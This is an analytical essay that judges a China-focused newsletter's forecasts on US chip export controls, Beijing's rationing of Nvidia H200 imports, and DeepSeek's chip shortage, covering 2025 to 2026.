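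The first reports from Beijing suggested that it might allow limited purchases. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, cited a Financial Times report that regulators were discussing an approval process in which buyers would have to explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had backed the sales, was also relying on news reports but was more pessimistic. "They're rejecting our chips," he said that Friday, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

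In January 2026 BIS put the offer into a rule that allowed case-by-case licences. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. On 13 January, Bishop (2026), in *CCDI; H200s; US-China; Zhong Caiwen; Short newsletter today*, wrote that the "will they or won't they" saga was continuing. He cited a report in The Information, a technology publication, that China was restricting purchases to special circumstances. The free part of the newsletter ends as he begins to quote the report.

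### What reached China in 2026

By mid-May the US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but no chips had shipped. In *April Politburo meeting; Manus mess*, published on 28 April, Bishop (2026) still stood by his account of the study session and reprinted Xi's passage on chips and software as his reason for calling the session bad news for Nvidia. The rest of the year's story comes from officials, news agencies and Nvidia rather than from Sinocism.

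On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that the number of licensed buyers was still growing. The need for American permission was therefore no longer holding up most of the chips.

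That month The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

H200 deliveries began in August under Chinese import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that US licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Ten buyers at that limit would account for the million chips that the Institute for Progress had estimated. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* put the early deliveries at about 20,000. At the end of the month, Stan (2026) noted in *Nvidia ships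 first H200 chips to China* that Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October, more than that forecast but far less than Huang had hoped. In August 2025 he had valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year and expected it to grow by half annually, which would make it $75 billion in 2026, or nearly $19 billion a quarter. Nvidia's sales were about an eighth of that.

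AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from early November, cited two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to the mainland. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. If the $2.4 billion had covered all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for only $4,000. Yet a server with eight H200s had cost roughly 2 million yuan in China a year earlier, or about $35,000 a chip. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or Reuters' sources had the number wrong.

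On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board, and that Colette Kress, the finance chief, would take over temporarily. It gave no reason. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story, Huang stepped down while facing allegations about his private life, one of which involved an alleged Chinese spy. On 17 November Kress told investors, without explaining why, that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no plans to resume.

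The halt may have had American causes, so it does not necessarily show that Beijing had made a final refusal. Tao and Chi (2026) reported in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that Nvidia's board had just set up a committee on national security and export controls and that Washington was tightening its restrictions again. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stop sending chips to China, which was not letting them in.

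### Why Beijing held them back

Bargaining explains the events of 2025 fairly well. China's refusals cost Nvidia money, Huang lobbied Trump for months, and Trump offered a much stronger chip, the H200. Lutnick said the decision came out of conversations between Trump and Huang. But if Beijing had been holding out for a better chip, it should have bought the H200 in quantity once it was available. Beijing could still have been waiting for a Blackwell. Only an American offer of one could disprove that, and Blackwell chips remained under US export controls in November 2026. But such a ploy did China more harm the longer its companies went without chips they wanted.

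The American terms of sale cannot have been the main obstacle either. Chinese buyers were so desperate that they used middlemen, and by the end of October 2026 a seller in mainland China could ask more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, three times the price a year earlier. Companies willing to pay that would hardly give up over a 25 per cent charge. The chips in Hong Kong had also already left Nvidia or were ready to leave, but they lacked Chinese permission.

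Fear of backdoors probably made officials more cautious, as Bishop had predicted when he read about the security inspection. But Beijing let some of its most important AI developers train models on the H200, which it would hardly have done if it believed the chips were seriously compromised. Its behavior fits better with a worry that Washington could cut off the supply, because officials can reduce that risk by limiting how much companies depend on the chips.

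Rationing therefore fits the record best. Chinese companies get some H200s for training, where Nvidia's chips and software are hardest to replace, while Huawei and its Chinese rivals get the inference market, where their weaker chips are more useful and sales can fund better ones. This would also explain why Beijing did not want the H20, whose main strength was inference. Keeping most of the allowance abroad serves the same purpose, since a Chinese company can train a model in a foreign data centre without adding to the number of Nvidia chips at home.

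Bishop was closer to being right in August 2025 than in October. He had the direction of policy right, and the most powerful chip the US offered did not bring back Nvidia's old market. But he wrongly called it a "binary situation" in which China would either buy in bulk or close its market to Nvidia, and he never said how many chips would count as "bulk". In September he had raised the possibility that officials objected only to chips they could replace, but he left it out of the test. The high prices also suggest Lutnick was right that Chinese developers depended on Nvidia, but this dependence gave Washington little influence over their government.

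One set of orders could still undermine this account. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a total list price above $35 billion. These bulk orders would not meet Bishop's test, which required a chip far better than China's own, but they are hard to reconcile with a policy of reserving everyday AI work for Huawei. Companies had also ordered the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025, before the CAC told them to cancel.

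## What did Sinocism say the controls were doing to Chinese AI?

Bishop argued in January 2025 that a shortage of chips was holding Chinese AI back, and he kept writing about it. He later asked how soon Chinese factories could fill the gap, and he thought free Chinese models might win users abroad in the meantime. Later events support him most clearly on the shortage. Beijing let in some H200s because Chinese companies still needed them to train their best models.

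### DeepSeek's shortage of chips

DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer, startled investors in January 2025 with models that rivalled much more expensive American ones. On 22 January, Bishop (2025) asked in *Xi-Putin Chat; Trump gone soft on China?; TikTok’s US challenge; DeepSeek* whether this meant the chip controls had failed, or whether DeepSeek's engineers had made brilliant use of what they had and would hit a "ceiling" without large numbers of advanced chips. The free part of the newsletter ends after these questions.

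By the following Monday US technology shares were falling, Nvidia's especially. In *DeepSeek deep sixes US tech stocks; Wang Yi-Rubio call*, Bishop (2025) thought the reaction looked "overblown", though he told readers not to take investment advice from him. He wrote that DeepSeek had spent far more than the $6 million or so people were quoting, and that its leaders kept describing chip access as a bottleneck. According to a Wall Street Journal report he cited, the founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said so to China's premier, Li Qiang, a week earlier.

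Bishop was right about the money. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought DeepSeek had probably spent closer to $1 billion on its stock of chips and earlier research, more than 160 times the popular figure. CSET also noted that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, said the controls first had a real effect that month. DeepSeek's early success therefore showed how much the 2022 rules had let through, but it was a poor test of the stricter rules that followed.

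Nvidia responded to the sell-off by saying that inference needed large numbers of its chips. Bishop took this to mean that DeepSeek's methods would increase demand for the H20, and wrote that he "would not be surprised" if the Trump administration banned exports of the chip to China. The administration stopped the sales less than three months later. His forecast was hedged, but he had picked the right chip and understood why it mattered. When the restriction came, Stratechery concluded that Nvidia would apparently never be allowed to sell AI chips to China again, which the July reversal disproved.

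In June, *US-China Deal?; Rare earths; Xi and the propaganda tea leaves* (Bishop, 2025) relayed a report from The Information that a shortage of Nvidia server chips in China might slow the adoption of DeepSeek's next model, R2. Bishop gave the item a headline with a question mark and added no comment. The report was about customers' ability to run the model, so it fit his January point about the H20.

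DeepSeek's next major model, V4, did not appear until 24 April 2026. Bishop had expected it by mid-February, he said on the technology talk show TBPN in *Bill Bishop Thinks China’s Military is Still Deeply Corrupt* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, attributed the delay partly to moving the training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend and partly to changes in how DeepSeek made decisions. It also reported a serious training failure in mid-2025, so the chip shortage was probably one of several causes. Trivium China's *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) judged that V4 clearly lagged the leading American models and might not even beat the best Chinese ones.

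DeepSeek was more explicit about the difficulty of serving customers, and it was still short of chips fifteen months after Liang's meeting with the premier. In V4's technical report, as quoted in China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened*, the company wrote that a lack of high-end computing power made the throughput of the larger version, V4-Pro, "very limited". It expected to cut the price substantially in the second half of the year, once Huawei had released its Ascend 950 systems in volume.

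The controls explain only part of the gap between American and Chinese companies' spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculated that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, had spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But Bishop told TBPN that the sums Chinese AI companies were raising were almost a "rounding error" next to OpenAI's, so they could hardly have matched American spending even without the controls.

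Bishop thought the supply of chips still limited how many data centres China could build. He said in the same interview that energy was not a problem for China and that the country could build as many as it wanted "as long as they can get the chips".

How much the shortage matters depends on what China wants from AI. Bishop thought Beijing cared less about building the most powerful model than about getting useful AI into apps, medicine and ordinary businesses. A country with that aim can tolerate being some months behind, although it still needs many chips to serve its users. But American companies are using their AI to speed up work on the next generation, and the gap may be widening, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. If that continues, a shortage of computing power this year could leave Chinese developers further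 behind next year.

### Renting chips and copying models

Chinese companies eased the shortage by using chips outside China. The export rules restricted shipments of chips, but a company in Shanghai could still rent time on a server in another country. In October 2025 Bishop recommended an Associated Press investigation that had highlighted this "crazy loophole". He blamed lobbyists, clever lawyers and "feckless legislators" for keeping it open, and predicted that it would "no doubt remain open into the foreseeable future".

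The prediction held for about a year. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips. *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (Dent, 2026) called the new controls the most serious effort yet to close the loopholes, but argued that they left significant ones. Bishop was too certain, though he could hardly have foreseen the scandal that preceded the rule. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) estimated that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. By then Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang after 11 days, and he was telling Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

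Bishop probably exaggerated how much the loophole helped. He told TBPN that Chinese developers could get "as many Nvidia top end chips as they want" in overseas data centres. If that had been true, DeepSeek could have rented enough to serve V4-Pro properly, though foreign servers cost money and Beijing wanted DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. In the same interview, Bishop repeated a report in The Information that DeepSeek was training its new model on Blackwells, which the US had never allowed it to buy. That report is hard to reconcile with 36Kr's account of a move to Ascend, unless DeepSeek used different chips at different stages.

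Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, gets around a different part of the problem, because a developer that can collect millions of good answers from an American model needs fewer experiments of its own to find out what works. In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this covertly. Bishop (2026), in *DeepSeek distilling Open AI?; Japan seizes PRC fishing boat; US-China*, replied, "I thought this was an open secret?" He found it ironic that OpenAI was complaining of theft when it had itself used copyrighted work on an industrial scale, but thought the accusation, if true, would dent DeepSeek's reputation. He added that Kimi, another Chinese developer's model, had referred to itself as Claude. That is weaker evidence of distillation than it sounds, because a model can pick up the name from Claude's answers that other people have posted online.

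Outsiders cannot easily tell how much distillation helps. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, points out that the gains vary with the ability being copied and the skill of the developer copying it. The more distillation helps, the harder it is to judge the chip controls by the quality of Chinese models, because some of that quality comes from American computing power. But distillation cannot relieve the shortage DeepSeek described in April, since a distilled model still needs chips to answer its users.

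### Could China make enough of its own?

In May 2025, Bishop forecast that China would be short of AI chips for several years. In August, he wondered whether an expected increase in 7-nanometre chips would be enough to push Nvidia out. He connected the increase with a new government plan that called for better AI chips, software to go with them and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters.

In February 2026 he told TBPN that China could make "decent inference chips" but not the ones it needed for training, and that the H200 filled that gap. He expected Beijing to choose carefully who could order it and to make those buyers purchase Chinese chips as well. Deliveries began six months later, and this prediction matched the rationing that followed much better than the two outcomes he had posed earlier, bulk purchases or a closed market.

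China uses clusters to make up for weaker chips. One Ascend chip may do only a fraction of the work of an Nvidia chip, but Huawei can connect hundreds of them and sell the whole system. A source at a Chinese chipmaker told the business magazine Caixin, in a passage Bishop reproduced, that limits on manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory had forced companies to take this approach. Every added chip needs power and cooling and must exchange data with the rest, and a fault in one can disrupt the others. The source said these systems often cost tens of millions of yuan and were mainly for inference at large state-owned companies.

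According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek nevertheless optimized V4 for inference on Ascend chips rather than Nvidia's, reportedly at Beijing's direction, but still seemed extremely dependent on American technology. Bishop had said Chinese chips were good enough for inference. He had also forecast a shortage lasting several years, which held for at least the first year, since DeepSeek was still waiting for Ascend 950 systems in April 2026.

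Imran Khalid judges the controls more harshly in *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), citing increasingly mature Chinese chipmaking equipment and Huawei's plants in Shenzhen, which were aiming for commercial-scale 7-nanometre production as early as that year. But SMIC was already making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phone in 2023. More plants at the same level would ease the shortage without bringing China much closer to Nvidia's best chips. It is also hard to say how much of this progress the controls caused, because Xi wanted China to develop its own technology long before October 2022. Bishop told the New Yorker that China's desire for self-reliance was "completely legitimate", especially given what the US had cut off.

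Bishop was less patient with people who declared the equipment controls a failure. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending ion implanters, which alter silicon by firing charged atoms into it, to SMIC through South Korea without the required licence. Bishop called this "a slap on the wrist" and thought the executives responsible should go to jail. He said that anyone who called the controls a failure without discussing the cheating, or the loopholes that industry had lobbied for, was "not worth listening to". He had a point, since we can't learn much about how a strict rule would work from one full of exemptions. But lobbying and cheating are predictable, and a government has to take them into account when it decides whether a control is worth imposing.

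### The debate with Ben Thompson

*AI; Chips; Taiwan; PLAN down under; Capital outflows* (Bishop, 2025) summarized a proposal that Thompson, Bishop's podcast partner at Stratechery, made in February 2025. Thompson wanted Washington to drop all its controls on selling chips to China and let Chinese companies have their own designs made at TSMC in Taiwan with its latest technology, while greatly tightening controls on chipmaking equipment.

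Thompson's main concern was Taiwan. Stratechery's Daman Rangoola said the aim of ending the ban was to make China "just as dependent on Taiwan as we are". A war that stopped TSMC's factories would then hurt Chinese AI as much as American AI, which would give Beijing another reason to avoid one. Under the existing controls, China has less to lose from such a war. Thompson conceded that ending the ban "might be a mistake".

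Thompson and Bishop argued about the chip ban on Sinocism's podcast episode *Xi Jinping and China's Tech Companies*. The free show notes mention "an extended debate on the chip ban" but don't include either man's arguments. In the free text of the newsletter, Bishop raises only a practical difficulty. He asked how Trump's officials would persuade Japan and the Netherlands to stop their engineers from servicing machines in China when the Biden administration had failed to. Bishop had wanted those restrictions the previous summer, so he and Thompson presumably agreed on equipment. They must have disagreed about chips, at least by October, when Bishop praised the Institute for Progress's case against selling the B30A.

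Beijing's handling of the H200 counts against Thompson's plan, which needs Beijing to let Chinese companies become dependent on chips from Taiwan. When Washington offered the chips, Beijing held most of them back. Thompson could reply that Chinese officials had learned this caution from years of American restrictions and might have behaved differently without them. That may be true of 2022, but by 2025 Washington could not easily have persuaded them that it would never cut off the supply again. Thompson's plan would also have ended the shortage that DeepSeek complained of, in exchange for a dependence Beijing was determined to limit.

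### "Encircling the cities from the countryside"

DeepSeek lets anyone download and run its models. In January 2025 Bishop called this "a brilliant move" and expected it to divide the US and its close allies from the rest of the world, especially developing countries. In May he compared it to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside". Mao's Communists were too weak to take China's cities from the Nationalists, so they built up strength in rural areas first. In Bishop's version, roughly, China would offer free AI to the many countries that "don't really care" about Chinese data collection or propaganda, and gain economic and political influence there before challenging the US in richer markets. He thought a free model could spread Beijing's worldview better than almost any other channel it had.

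Giving a model away also suits a company with too few chips. DeepSeek has to supply the computing power when it serves a customer in Kenya, but if the customer downloads the model, somebody else supplies it. The chips most likely still come from Nvidia, because Huawei has few to spare for export. Bishop recognized this as the weak point in the Chinese strategy, and thought the US could defeat that strategy by getting the world used to better chips and offering better free models.

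This was how he explained Washington's decision that month to abandon the AI diffusion rule, which would have capped chip sales to most countries. He thought American policymakers had realized what DeepSeek might do in those markets, and that the change was "in part a reaction to that perceived threat". He offered no evidence for this motive, and the administration had an obvious commercial one, since it was arranging huge chip sales to the Middle East. Chinese analysts did not see the change as a relaxation. In an article Bishop translated, a research institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security described it as a new era of "AI containment" against China.

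The American side of the contest has gone only partly as Bishop hoped. The US still has better chips, but after Trump's decision on the H200, the Republican congressman Michael McCaul said that China had developed "the most advanced open-source models on the planet". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, models from Moonshot and Zhipu performed about as well as DeepSeek's on most public tests by April 2026, so developing countries had several Chinese models to choose from.
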